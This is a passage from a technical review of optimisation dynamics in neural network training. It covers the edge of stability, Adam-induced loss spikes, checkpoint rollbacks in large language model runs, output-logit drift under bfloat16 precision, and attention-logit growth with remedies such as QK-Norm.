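The expression in brackets is the gradient with its component along ∇S projected out. The weights follow the part of the downhill direction that leaves the sharpness unchanged, so they move along the boundary of the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. If going downhill would lower the sharpness, nothing is removed, and the weights leave the boundary and follow gradient flow again. When several eigenvalues reach 2/η, a covariance matrix replaces σ², and finding it requires solving a small optimisation problem at each moment.

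The projection explains how the loss can keep falling even though many individual steps raise it. The projected descent direction never points uphill, so the loss at the average position cannot rise. This loss falls more slowly than under gradient flow because the projection removes part of the gradient. The oscillating weights are on the walls of the valley, where the loss is higher on average by σ²/η, which is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 in the toy example. Changes in this extra loss cause the short-term rises in a loss curve and can hide the steady decrease at the average position.

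### How well the central flow fits

Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested the central flow on a vision transformer, an image classifier with the architecture of a language model, trained on part of CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness reached 200 around step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached 200 around step 3,600. Gradient flow stayed close to the real weights until the sharpness reached 200, then moved far from them, while the central flow stayed close. The formula for σ² also matched the measured size of the oscillation, and the central flow made good predictions on several other architectures.

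Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, measured the gap on three small networks: a fully connected one, a convolutional one and a vision transformer. They started each flow from the real weights 500 or 1,000 steps before the sharpness reached the threshold. On all three networks, the central flow stayed more than ten times closer to the centre of the oscillation than gradient flow did. They then trained the fully connected network until three eigenvalues had reached the threshold. The flows' error rose about tenfold when the second eigenvalue reached it and doubled when the third did, but was still less than a tenth of gradient flow's error.

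Cohen, Damian and colleagues report that the central flow becomes less accurate as the learning rate grows, and that large spikes in the loss can also make it inaccurate. On some problems, small errors build up over time. Spikes and accumulated errors seem to be more common with cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models.

The derivation is also informal. It never defines precisely what stretch of time it averages over, and it drops higher-order terms without bounding them. Berthier's paper partly addresses these gaps. It considers losses that consist of a steep valley plus a much weaker slope along the valley floor, and lets the strength of that slope, ε, shrink towards zero. Three timescales then separate. The weights cross the valley at every step, a cycle of self-stabilisation takes on the order of 1/√ε steps, and movement along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε steps. Averaging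 over the two faster timescales gives the central flow. Berthier describes the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence, because the method matches terms of equal size but does not prove that the leftover error is small. The calculation also assumes that the limiting path stays where the sharpness is at most 2/η.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues assume that dS/dt is zero because experiments show that the sharpness remains steady, so the central flow cannot explain why it does. The central flow predicts the path of a run, given that the run is stable. The stability itself has to be explained by the feedback between oscillation and sharpness.

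Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, builds that feedback into a continuous model. The centre of the oscillation moves along the average of the gradients at its two ends, the direction of oscillation follows the sharpest eigenvector, and the size of the oscillation obeys

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

with time now scaled so that one step takes η units. Nothing in these equations fixes the sharpness at 2/η, but it settles there anyway. Because the oscillation needs time to grow, the sharpness first overshoots the threshold and then swings around it with decreasing size, as it does in real runs. The central flow misses this, since it stops the sharpness exactly at the threshold. The rod flow that Regis and Chewi study also gives the oscillation its own equation. They show that averaging it over the cycles of self-stabilisation gives the central flow, so the two models describe the same process at different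 levels of detail.

Marion also used the model to study the loss spike that often appears when a run first reaches the edge. Starting with a larger oscillation reduced both the overshoot and the spike, as the toy loss would suggest. Simulating the motion of the centre in finer steps removed the spike without disturbing the self-stabilisation, and the simulation stayed stable even at some learning rates where gradient descent diverged. This suggests that the spike and some of the divergences come from taking the sudden turn in too large a step. Marion tested this on a small network with 400 training images and proposes finer steps near the onset as a possible remedy in larger runs.

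### What a final sharpness value leaves out

If a run with a learning rate of 0.01 ends with a sharpness of 200, the final weights don't show whether training was ever unstable. The sharpness may have drifted up to 200 just as training ended, or the run may have spent thousands of steps bouncing across a valley. With cross-entropy loss, the final value can be even less informative. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that the sharpness typically drops at the end of training, because the loss curves less as the network becomes more confident. A run can therefore spend much of its time at the edge of stability and finish well below it.

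Final weights arguably provided one of the first clues. In 2018, before anyone had described the edge of stability in detail, Wu, Ma and E reported that the minima found by gradient descent had a sharpness of about 2/η, and that gradient descent cannot settle at a sharper minimum. This limit explains which end points are possible, but it would also hold if every run diverged. As Damian and colleagues note, it gives no mechanism by which a run avoids the sharper minima.

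Gradient descent converges because negative feedback keeps the sharpness small during training, "not because the sharpness is 'already' small," as Cohen, Damian and colleagues put it. The best evidence is the run in which the learning rate fell from 2/200 to 2/300 and the sharpness then rose from 200 to 300. If the sharpness had stopped at 200 because the loss had no sharper regions, the cut would not have changed it. The larger learning rate must therefore have been holding it down.

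### Why sharpness rises

Self-stabilisation explains why the sharpness stops rising, but not why it rises in the first place. Cohen, Damian and colleagues say that this rise, called progressive sharpening, remains theoretically unexplained. Experiments offer some hints, because the effect is weaker in wide networks, in shallow ones and on easy tasks. In one infinite-width limit, the Hessian doesn't change during training.

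*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that, in a very small network with certain starting weights, the sharpness rises at every step until it passes 2/η. It rises because some of the network's scores move towards zero, where the network is most uncertain and the logistic loss curves most. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) finds a different cause in deep linear networks, an imbalance in the label noise. Its theory covers small learning rates and does not reproduce the edge of stability. These may be separate causes of the same behaviour, and neither result shows which of them matters in a large nonlinear network.

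Sharpness doesn't always rise, either. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) observed no progressive sharpening when the learning rate was high enough to hold the sharpness below its starting value. The paper treats the tendency to sharpen as a property of the loss that appears only when the learning rate is low enough to let sharpness rise. Theory can predict what gradient descent will do on a loss with this tendency, but it can't yet predict how strong the tendency will be from the architecture and data alone.

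### Mini-batch training

Almost nobody trains neural networks on full batches, which is a serious objection to explanations based on full-batch training. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues raised this objection themselves. They wrote that with mini-batches the sharpness does not level off at any particular value, although the learning rate and batch size strongly affect it.

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, argue that the threshold still applies but that researchers were measuring the wrong curvature. Each step responds to the loss on one mini-batch, and that loss has its own gradient g and its own Hessian H. They define a quantity called Batch Sharpness:

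Batch Sharpness = average of (g·Hg) / average of ‖g‖²

Both averages run over the possible mini-batches. The ratio measures how sharply the loss on a batch curves along the step computed from that batch. In Andreyev and Beneventano's experiments, it rose during training until it reached 2/η and then stayed near that value, whatever the batch size. This held across several architectures and a range of learning rates, on both CIFAR-10 and a set of photographed house numbers. The ordinary sharpness of the full loss levelled off at a lower value, which was lower still for smaller batches. Andreyev and Beneventano left open why this happens; *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes an explanation.

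A measurement of 2/η is weak evidence of instability by itself. Andreyev and Beneventano found that a similar ratio, computed from the Hessian of the full loss, is near 2/η whenever the weights oscillate, whatever the cause. Sampling noise alone keeps mini-batch training oscillating a little, so the ratio is near 2/η even on a quadratic whose curvature is far too low to cause instability.

To tell the two kinds of oscillation apart, they raised the learning rate or reduced the batch size in the middle of a run. If noise is the cause, the oscillation should widen and then settle again. If the curvature is at its limit, the weights should be thrown out of the valley and the loss should jump. These changes made the loss jump only after Batch Sharpness had reached 2/η. The loss also jumped occasionally without any change, which they attribute to unlucky sequences of unusually sharp batches. In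 those cases, Batch Sharpness shot up, fell quickly, and then began to climb back to the threshold.

This is good evidence that a similar feedback operates in mini-batch training, at least for small image classifiers. However, the central flow, Edge Flow and rod flow predict the path of training only for full-batch training. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) notes that there is no definitive proof that language models follow the same dynamics. Language models train on mini-batches, usually see each text only once, and use optimisers such as Adam, for which a different measure of curvature matters.

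## Loss spikes caused by the optimiser's memory

Adam divides each weight's step by √v, the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. This average can cause a loss spike, a sudden large rise in the loss, on problems where plain gradient descent converges smoothly. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens, first on a loss with a single weight and then in neural networks.

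### A spike on a loss with constant curvature

Bai and colleagues' simplest example is the loss L(θ) = ½θ². Its curvature is 1 everywhere, so gradient descent converges at any learning rate below 2. They ran Adam on it with β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.99 and learning rates far below 2. The loss fell steadily, then jumped to a much higher value.

The gradient of this loss is θ itself, so it shrinks as θ approaches zero. As the gradient shrinks, so does v, and the effective step size, η/√v, grows. At every learning rate tested, the loss jumped when η/√v reached about 38.

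The number 38 comes from momentum. Without momentum, the limit for a curvature of 1 would be 2, as it is for gradient descent. But Adam moves along m, an average of recent gradients. When the weight overshoots at every step, those gradients alternate in sign and mostly cancel. With β₁ = 0.9, an alternating gradient of size 1 leaves an average of only 0.1/1.9, or 1/19. The effective step size can therefore be 19 times larger before the overshoots start to grow:

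2 × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) = 2 × 1.9/0.1 = 38

The curvature never changed, so the shape of the loss cannot have caused the spike. Rounding errors did not cause it either. In one run with a learning rate of 0.001, Bai and colleagues raised ε, the small constant that Adam adds to √v, to 0.001. This keeps the effective step size below 1, and the loss fell to about 10⁻³⁰⁰ without a spike. AdaGrad, an older optimiser, adds up squared gradients without discounting old ones, so its effective step size can only shrink and it cannot spike in this way.

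### The condition for a whole network

In a network, every weight has its own v and therefore its own effective step size. Let H be the Hessian and D the diagonal matrix whose entries are 1/(√v̂ + ε), one for each weight. Adam is stable on a local quadratic approximation of the loss if

largest eigenvalue of DH < (2/η) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

The product DH is the preconditioned Hessian, and its largest eigenvalue is the preconditioned sharpness. With β₁ = 0.9, the limit is 38/η.

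*Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) derives this condition by treating v as fixed. Adam with a fixed v is gradient descent with momentum and a separate learning rate for each weight, and that algorithm has a known stability limit. Real Adam keeps changing v, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether the limit still applied. In full-batch training on several image classifiers, the preconditioned sharpness rose to 38/η and stayed there. On one network this held for values of β₂ from 0.9 to 0.999. The ordinary sharpness usually kept rising, because Adam can compensate for a sharper region by increasing v.

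A run can therefore spend a long time at Adam's own edge of stability without a large spike. Bai and colleagues asked why some runs stay there while others spike.

### Why v reacts too late

An update raises v only if the new squared gradient is larger than v. After a period of shrinking gradients, v consists mostly of contributions from earlier, larger gradients. Suppose β₂ = 0.99 and the gradient is a tenth the size of √v. The next v is then 0.9901 times the old one. If the gradient doubles, the factor is 0.9904, so v still falls at almost the same rate. Bai and colleagues call this the decoupling of v from the squared gradient.

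In one of their runs on ½θ², the effective step size crossed the threshold at step 782 and the gradient began to grow, but √v kept falling by about 0.5% per step until step 845. At that rate, η/√v would have climbed from 38 to about 52 over those steps. In a run with β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, v followed the gradient closely, and the run settled into steady oscillations instead.

The process is easier to follow without momentum. The threshold for η/√v is then 2, and the updates are

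θ(t+1) = (1 − η/√v(t))θ(t)

v(t+1) = β₂v(t) + (1 − β₂)θ(t)²

With η = 0.1 and β₂ = 0.9, a run in which θ has already shrunk to 0.0001 while √v is still 0.053 continues like this:

| Step | √v | η/√v | Size of θ | Loss | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.053 | 1.90 | 0.0001 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | v decays and the loss still falls |
| 2 | 0.047 | 2.11 | 0.00009 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | θ starts to grow |
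| 9 | 0.033 | 3.05 | 0.0013 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | θ grows while v still falls |
| 13 | 0.027 | 3.71 | 0.036 | 0.0007 | v is at its lowest |
| 16 | 0.088 | 1.13 | 0.36 | 0.07 | v has grown and the loss peaks |
| 18 | 0.136 | 0.73 | 0.014 | 0.0001 | the loss falls again |

By the time v starts to rise, θ is about 400 times its smallest size, and it grows another tenfold before v catches up. Bai and colleagues prove that this version of Adam goes through five stages if β₂ is large enough and θ starts far enough from zero: the loss falls steadily, v decays, the loss rises while v is still falling, v grows, and the loss falls again. The table begins in the second stage. They also prove that common learning-rate schedules don't prevent the instability when β₂ is close enough to 1. The schedules in the proof shrink the learning rate as a power of time, while v decays exponentially, so η/√v eventually crosses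 the threshold.

Decoupling does not always lead to a spike. *Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials* (2026) studies losses such as x⁴, whose curvature vanishes at the minimum. A growing effective step size can help on these losses because the slope becomes very gentle. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.91, v decayed on its own and Adam converged exponentially fast, down to machine precision. With β₂ = 0.895, a sharp spike interrupted the same fast convergence. A decaying v risks a spike only if the effective step size grows faster than the curvature falls.

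### Curvature along the gradient

The stability condition determines when some direction is unstable, but not when the loss will rise. As with gradient descent, the oscillation takes time to grow, and progress in other directions can keep the loss falling meanwhile.

For gradient descent, a second-order expansion gives the change in the loss over one step:

change in loss ≈ −η‖g‖² + ½η² g·Hg

This is positive when (g·Hg)/‖g‖², the curvature along the gradient, exceeds 2/η. For Adam, Bai and colleagues replace H with Ĥ, which is DH multiplied by (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁), so that the threshold is again 2/η. They tested this measure on a small network that learned sin x + sin 4x. The largest eigenvalue of Ĥ exceeded 2/η at ten points in training, but the loss spiked only seven times, and only when the curvature along the gradient was also above the threshold.

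The formula is nearly the same as the condition for the next step to raise the loss, so it can give little warning. It is more useful for diagnosis than for prediction, because it shows that a given rise came from overshooting and not, say, from a batch of unusual data.

### Tests on larger networks

A two-layer network on a 50-dimensional regression task behaved much like the single-weight example. Its ordinary sharpness settled early, while its preconditioned sharpness kept rising because v was falling. The preconditioned sharpness passed the threshold at step 179. The curvature along the gradient passed it at step 184, when the loss spiked, and the loss began to recover at step 206. When Bai and colleagues repeated the run but raised ε to 0.1 at step 184, the spike disappeared. The two runs were identical until then, so this is good evidence that the spike depended on Adam's effective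 step size. The measurements of v, rather than this intervention, show why the step size had become too large.

They also trained a 10-million-parameter transformer, the architecture of language models, on synthetic sequences, and its loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, v for the embeddings and for part of the attention layers shrank by a factor of 0.999003 per step, almost exactly the β₂ of 0.999. Noise from the mini-batches sometimes pushed the curvature along the gradient above 2/η briefly without any spike. Bai and colleagues therefore required the curvature to stay above this threshold for three consecutive steps, and this rule matched all seven spikes. However, they devised the rule after seeing the false alarms, so the match is weaker evidence than it would be on a new run. Retraining with β₂ = 0.9 largely eliminated the spikes.

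The largest test used a language model with 187 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. Its loss spiked repeatedly with β₂ = 0.999 and less often with 0.9 and 0.85. Before one spike that was examined closely, the gradients in certain layers became very small, and during the spike the curvature along the gradient exceeded 2/η. This pattern fits the theory, but the proofs cover only the single-weight loss, and measuring the curvature takes a lot of compute for models much larger than this one.

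### The sharper-valley explanation

In an older explanation, Li, Xu and Zhang (2023) attribute spikes to the shape of the loss itself. They propose in *Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks* that in some regions the loss gets sharper as it gets lower, so moving downhill eventually makes gradient descent unstable. Their toy example, (50x + 200)y² − x + 5, has the same form as the toy loss used earlier to illustrate self-stabilisation. Both describe a valley whose floor slopes down towards its narrow end. The same feedback operates here, but the correction comes late enough to be visible as a spike.

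Li and colleagues trained several small networks with full-batch gradient descent. In the individual spikes they examined, the loss rose while the sharpness was above 2/η and fell while it was below. After a spike, the loss comes down in far fewer steps than it took to descend from the same level originally, and they acknowledge that the shape of the valley doesn't explain this speed. They suggest that a spike mostly disturbs the slowly varying part of the network's output, which networks learn fastest.

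Gradient descent has no v, so a delay in v cannot explain its spikes. The curvature of ½θ² is the same everywhere, so a spike on that loss cannot come from entering a sharper valley. In a network trained with Adam, both can contribute, because the preconditioned sharpness rises when the curvature grows or v shrinks. Ziming Liu's *Optimization 4* (2026) gives a two-weight example in which both happen. The spikes came about every 250 steps. Between them, v shrank by a factor of 0.999 per step, or about 22% over 250 steps, while the curvature slowly increased.

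Describing the loss by its curvature at a single point can also greatly understate how easily a network spikes. Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, trained six small networks with many combinations of β₁ and β₂ and mapped which combinations produced large recurring spikes. They did the same for the quadratic loss ½θ². With β₁ = 0.9, the spiking range starts at a β₂ of about 0.987 on their fitted curve for the quadratic, but at about 0.73 for a small transformer that learned modular division.

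Tang and colleagues examined the loss along the direction of Adam's step to find out why. The loss was roughly quadratic near the minimum, but only over a distance comparable to one typical step. Beyond that it rose far more steeply, roughly as the eleventh power of the distance in the modular-division network. They show that cross-entropy produces such a steep rise when the network is confident in its predictions. One-weight losses with a similarly steep rise gave a boundary much more like that of the networks, although they fitted the formula for its position and have not derived it.

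The delay in v explains how the effective step size becomes too large, and the shape of the loss affects both the threshold for instability and how severe the spike is. The effect of β₂ varies between experiments. In Liu's example, a larger β₂ made spikes less frequent because v took longer to decay, and Tang and colleagues also found longer intervals between spikes as β₂ approached 1. The 187-million-parameter model showed the opposite. One possible reason is that a lower β₂ makes individual spikes smaller. In a small network, Bai and colleagues saw that lowering β₂ turned large spikes into smaller, denser oscillations, which would be hard to see in the noisy loss curve of a language model.

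### What the saved weights leave out

The loss, gradient and curvature computed from the weights alone at step 2 of the table above do not indicate that the loss is about to rise more than ten-million-fold. With the same weights, if √v had been 0.2 instead of 0.047, the next step would have halved θ.

To find out how close a run is to a spike of this kind at a given step, researchers need the optimiser state from that step, along with the learning rate and β₁. Estimating v from gradients at the saved weights isn't enough, because it gives the value v would have if it had kept up with the gradient, and in a decoupled run it has not. At step 2, this estimate would put the effective step size at about 1,100, when it was really 2.11.

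### Spikes in a 375-billion-parameter run

*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, describes the training of six language models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. It counts the spikes in every pre-training run, a full record that few developers publish. The team trained all six models using Adam with β₂ = 0.95 and clipped large gradients, but spikes still occurred, so a fairly short memory does not prevent them all.

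The team's detection rule compares each loss with its recent history:

z = (loss − recent median) / (1.4826 × recent median deviation)

The median deviation is the typical distance of the loss from its median, and both use a trailing window of 1% of the run. A spike begins when z exceeds 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three steps. The team applied this rule to the steps that led to the released model and to branches that it discarded after going back to an earlier checkpoint.

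| Run | Spikes on the kept branch | Spikes on discarded branches | Share in the first 40% of training | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7B | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 |
| 7B | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 |
| 32B | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 |
| 36B | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 |

An even spread would put 40% of spikes in the first 40% of training, so in several runs spikes were almost as common late in training as early on. The exception is the smallest model, at 0.9B, which was also the only one whose learning rate decayed during pre-training. The team suspects that holding the learning rate at its peak kept the other runs prone to spikes. That is plausible, but the 0.9B model also differed from the others in size, vocabulary and amount of data.

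The gradient norm, or length of the gradient, gave almost no warning. In the 375B run, an increase of one standard deviation over the last ten steps nearly doubled the odds of a spike, but changes 11 to 100 steps before it made no measurable difference. The team notes that the late increase may already be part of the spike. This is consistent with Bai and colleagues' finding that gradients shrink in advance, because they saw the shrinkage in particular layers, which a norm over the whole model can hide.

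Most spikes in the 375B run were harmless, and half of the spikes on the kept branch in phase 1 lasted four steps or fewer. In one of the harmful ones, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. An automatic monitor checked the loss every 30 minutes and restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble if ten consecutive losses were all above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2. Engineers could also order a rollback, the team's term for going back further than the latest checkpoint. They did this 40 times, by up to 4,217 steps, and 35 of these rollbacks followed a spike.

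Restarting from the latest checkpoint did not always work. Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the monitor restarted the run from step 199,500. Six restarts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked within a few steps of it. A rollback to step 196,000 got the run past this point, but new spikes appeared further on. The run restarted more than forty times from step 200,500 before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past them.

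The successful rollback reached step 199,538 with different weights and a different optimiser state, so something in the state saved at step 199,500 must have made a spike there likely. The episode doesn't show whether the weights or the optimiser state was responsible. Pairing the weights from one branch with the optimiser state from the other would test this directly.

Rolling back training after a loss spike is an old practice. According to *COPUS* (2026), Google's engineers saw about 20 spikes while training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. Each time, they returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipped the data that had set off the spike. Some newer systems roll back automatically, but only for wide spikes, since training recovers from narrow ones on its own.

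The batch that triggers a loss spike is at most part of the cause. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) note in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* that when the PaLM team replayed the same batches from a different checkpoint, no spike occurred. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments on smaller models, skipping the triggering batches and restoring an earlier optimiser state only postponed the next spike. They conclude that these spikes depend on the weights or the optimiser state as well as the data. Adding adjustable scale factors to the normalisation layers greatly reduced the spikes, so the network's design matters too.

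It isn't clear that engineers should undo every spike. In small transformers with 1,800 training examples, Bai and colleagues found that the loss on unseen data improved quickly after some spikes and stopped improving after others, and that some runs never recovered from a spike. The curvature along the gradient exceeded 2/η in all of these cases, so crossing that threshold does not predict which outcome will follow.

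Rollbacks also limit what later researchers can see. In phase 1 of the 375B run, 69% of the spikes happened on discarded branches, although this figure counts a spike again each time the run replayed the same steps. The released model descends only from the kept branch, so its weights contain no evidence of what happened on the others. Outsiders know about the discarded spikes only because the K2 Team published its training logs. The model's sequence of checkpoints is also incomplete because phase 2 started from the phase 1 weights with a new optimiser state and a new learning-rate warm-up.

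## Slow drift that ends in divergence

The spikes in the K2 Team's runs developed within a few steps, and going back to an earlier checkpoint eventually got training past them. A rollback helps much less when the cause has been building up for most of the run, because every recent checkpoint already contains it. Chen and colleagues mainly study these slower failures, which they call time-bomb spikes. The loss looks healthy for most of training, then rises and never recovers.

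### How the average output drifts

The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to logit i is pᵢ − yᵢ, where pᵢ is the predicted probability of token i and yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The p's and the y's each add up to 1, so these gradients sum to zero over the vocabulary, and so do the gradients of the output weights. Plain gradient descent therefore raises some logits and lowers others without changing their average.

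Adam breaks this balance because it divides each weight's step by that weight's √v. Rare tokens usually have small gradients, so their v is small and their steps are relatively large. The table shows an example with three tokens, where each logit is a single weight. Gradient descent uses a learning rate of 0.1, and Adam uses 0.03 with m equal to the current gradient.

| Token | Probability | Gradient | Gradient descent step | √v | Adam step |
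|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.7 | −0.3 | +0.03 | 0.3 | +0.03 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.2 | −0.03 |
| C (rare) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | | −0.02 |

The loss does not reverse this drift, because adding the same number c to every logit leaves the probabilities, the loss and the gradients unchanged. It multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(c), which cancels. Earlier researchers had traced the drift to Adam. Chen and colleagues asked how a shift that doesn't change the softmax output could make training diverge.

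### What low precision loses

Their answer is rounding. Most large runs do their matrix multiplications in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring values therefore grows with their size. In the table, two logits always differ by 0.9, so the second token's probability should always be 0.71:

| Exact logits | Gap between bfloat16 values | Stored logits | Resulting probability |
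|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 and 0.9 | 0.004 | 0 and 0.898 | 0.71 |
| 30.0 and 30.9 | 0.125 | 30 and 30.875 | 0.71 |
| 100.0 and 100.9 | 0.5 | 100 and 101 | 0.73 |
| 300.0 and 300.9 | 2 | 300 and 300 | 0.50 |
| 300.5 and 301.4 | 2 | 300 and 302 | 0.88 |

Softmax code usually subtracts the largest logit before taking exponentials, but this can't restore differences between logits that rounding has already removed. The damage depends on how large the average logit is relative to the spread of the logits. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the rounding error, also measured relative to the spread, grew with this ratio.

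### Testing drift and precision separately

Their main runs trained a model with 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the Chinchilla ratio, at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Two of these runs had nearly the same loss for most of training. Then the loss began to rise steadily in the run with the higher learning rate, while its logits grew faster and faster. Shorter runs can end before the loss starts to rise, without showing the problem.

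To test the role of precision, Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens and changed the number format of the output layer alone. "Mixed" precision, the usual choice for large runs, computes in bfloat16 but stores the weights in 32 bits. "True" bfloat16 also stores the output weights and their optimiser state in 16 bits. The table gives the number of seeds, out of five, whose loss rose late in training and stayed up:

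| Output layer | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Mixed | – | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| True bfloat16 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The logits also grew in the 32-bit runs, which stayed stable, so growing logits alone do not cause the failure. Low precision alone does not cause it either, because mixed-precision runs stayed stable when Chen and colleagues kept the logits from growing.

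They did this by switching only the output layer from AdamW to mini-batch gradient descent with momentum, which preserves the zero sum. The momentum had to be 0.99 instead of the usual 0.9, because most output weights take much smaller steps without Adam's rescaling. At 404 million parameters, the final loss was competitive with other remedies. Raising AdamW's own β₁ to 0.99 in the output layer recovered much of the improvement in loss, but every AdamW variant still failed at the highest learning rate. With true bfloat16, the new optimiser prevented divergence, but the final loss was noticeably higher than with the alternatives.

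One alternative is z-loss, already a standard safeguard, which adds a small multiple of (log Z)² to the loss, where Z is the softmax denominator. Adding c to every logit adds c to log Z, so the loss changes when all the logits shift together, and the gradient can correct the drift. Another alternative subtracts the average output weights after every step. With either alternative, or with the changed optimiser, none of the five seeds diverged at the learning rate of 0.1, and the rounding error stayed small.

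Rounding of the logits may be only part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues also tried a version of cross-entropy that removes a different numerical error, in the gradient. In mixed precision, the usual choice, this prevented all five failures within the 16 billion tokens, even though the logits and their rounding error kept growing, so failure there may require both kinds of error. In true bfloat16, the correction only delayed the failures.

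The experiments cover models from 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the evidence on delayed divergence comes from the 28-million and 404-million models. Chen and colleagues provoked the failures by using high learning rates without the weight decay that would have delayed them. They acknowledge that the findings may not apply to failures that arise naturally in larger models.

Unlike a stale v in Adam, this drift is visible in the saved weights, as a shift in the average of the output weights over the vocabulary. But subtracting that average gives a network that makes the same predictions in exact arithmetic, so comparing what the two networks compute would not reveal that only the original is close to failure. The saved weights also don't include the run's numerical precision, which determined whether the drift did any harm.

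### Growing attention logits

Chen and colleagues' models all included a safeguard against another kind of slow growth, in the attention layers. These layers determine how much each token draws on the other tokens in the text. Every token has a query vector q and a key vector k, and the attention logit for tokens i and j is

zᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d

where d is the number of entries in each vector. Softmax turns the logits for token i into weights that add up to 1. A layer repeats this calculation in several parallel units called heads.

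The danger in attention layers is that the differences between logits grow. If all queries and keys become three times as long, every logit becomes nine times as large. Logits of 2 and 1, which give attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27, become 18 and 9, which give 0.9999 and 0.0001. The sensitivity of the first weight, p, to its own logit is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.20 to about 0.0001. The softmax is then saturated, meaning that the head puts nearly all its weight on one token and the gradient can barely change which one.

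Researchers had documented this failure in a 22-billion-parameter image model. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reproduced it in much smaller language models by raising the learning rate. The attention logits grew because the queries and keys got longer, not because they pointed in more similar directions. The logits also grew in a form of attention without softmax, so softmax saturation can't be what starts the growth. Normalising the queries and keys prevented the failure and let a 1.2-billion-parameter model train at a learning rate of 0.3.

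Wortsman and colleagues also predicted a training failure. They recorded the largest attention logit at step 2,000 for several model sizes and learning rates, and every run in which this logit exceeded 10,000 diverged. They fitted curves to these measurements and predicted that the largest logit in a 4.8-billion-parameter model would exceed 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained the model, it diverged, and its largest logit was close to the predicted value.

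To test whether large logits do harm by themselves, they forced the logits of a 10-million-parameter network to a chosen scale. The loss got worse at a scale of around 1,000. At 10,000, the network did worse than a model that predicts each token only from the one before it.

### Current remedies

Normalising queries and keys, now usually called QK-Norm, has become common. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) mentions OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 as examples. QK-Norm gives all queries and keys roughly the same length, apart from learned scale factors, so a logit depends mainly on the angle between its query and key.

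But the lengths of queries and keys also carry information. A longer query makes a token's attention more selective, and a longer key changes how strongly a token attracts attention from others. When Tao and colleagues swapped key lengths between tokens in a 190-million-parameter model without QK-Norm, the loss rose by 0.188. With QK-Norm it rose by only 0.0001, because the model had little length information to lose. Their alternative to QK-Norm converts the input from which queries and keys are computed into sines and cosines whose overall size is fixed. It gave a lower validation loss than QK-Norm at all five model sizes they tried, with 2.86 versus 2.90 at 7 billion parameters.

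QK-Norm doesn't always stop the growth. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), which describes a model that makes predictions from tables, reports that attention scales grew in longer runs and larger models. Without QK-Norm, the growth ended in abrupt rises in the gradient and the loss. In runs with QK-Norm, its learned scale factors kept growing while the loss stayed nearly constant, and the gradient norm rose only later. The released model uses QK-Norm without the learned factors.

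*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar gap. The developers trained with Muon, an optimiser that updates each weight matrix as a whole, and normalised all the heads of a layer together. A few heads could still grow much larger than the rest, so the logits kept growing. Normalising each head separately suppressed this growth.

Another remedy, QK-Clip, comes from the language model Kimi K2. It shrinks a head's query and key weights whenever the head's largest logit passes a threshold. Comparisons of normalisation and clipping have produced conflicting results. In a 400-million-parameter run, *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) found lower logits and fewer large gradient spikes with normalisation than with clipping. *DriveZero* (2026), which trained a self-driving model, found a largest logit of 5,125 with normalisation and 995 with clipping. The better choice probably depends on the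 architecture and on how developers set the clipping threshold.

### Divergence caused by noisy data

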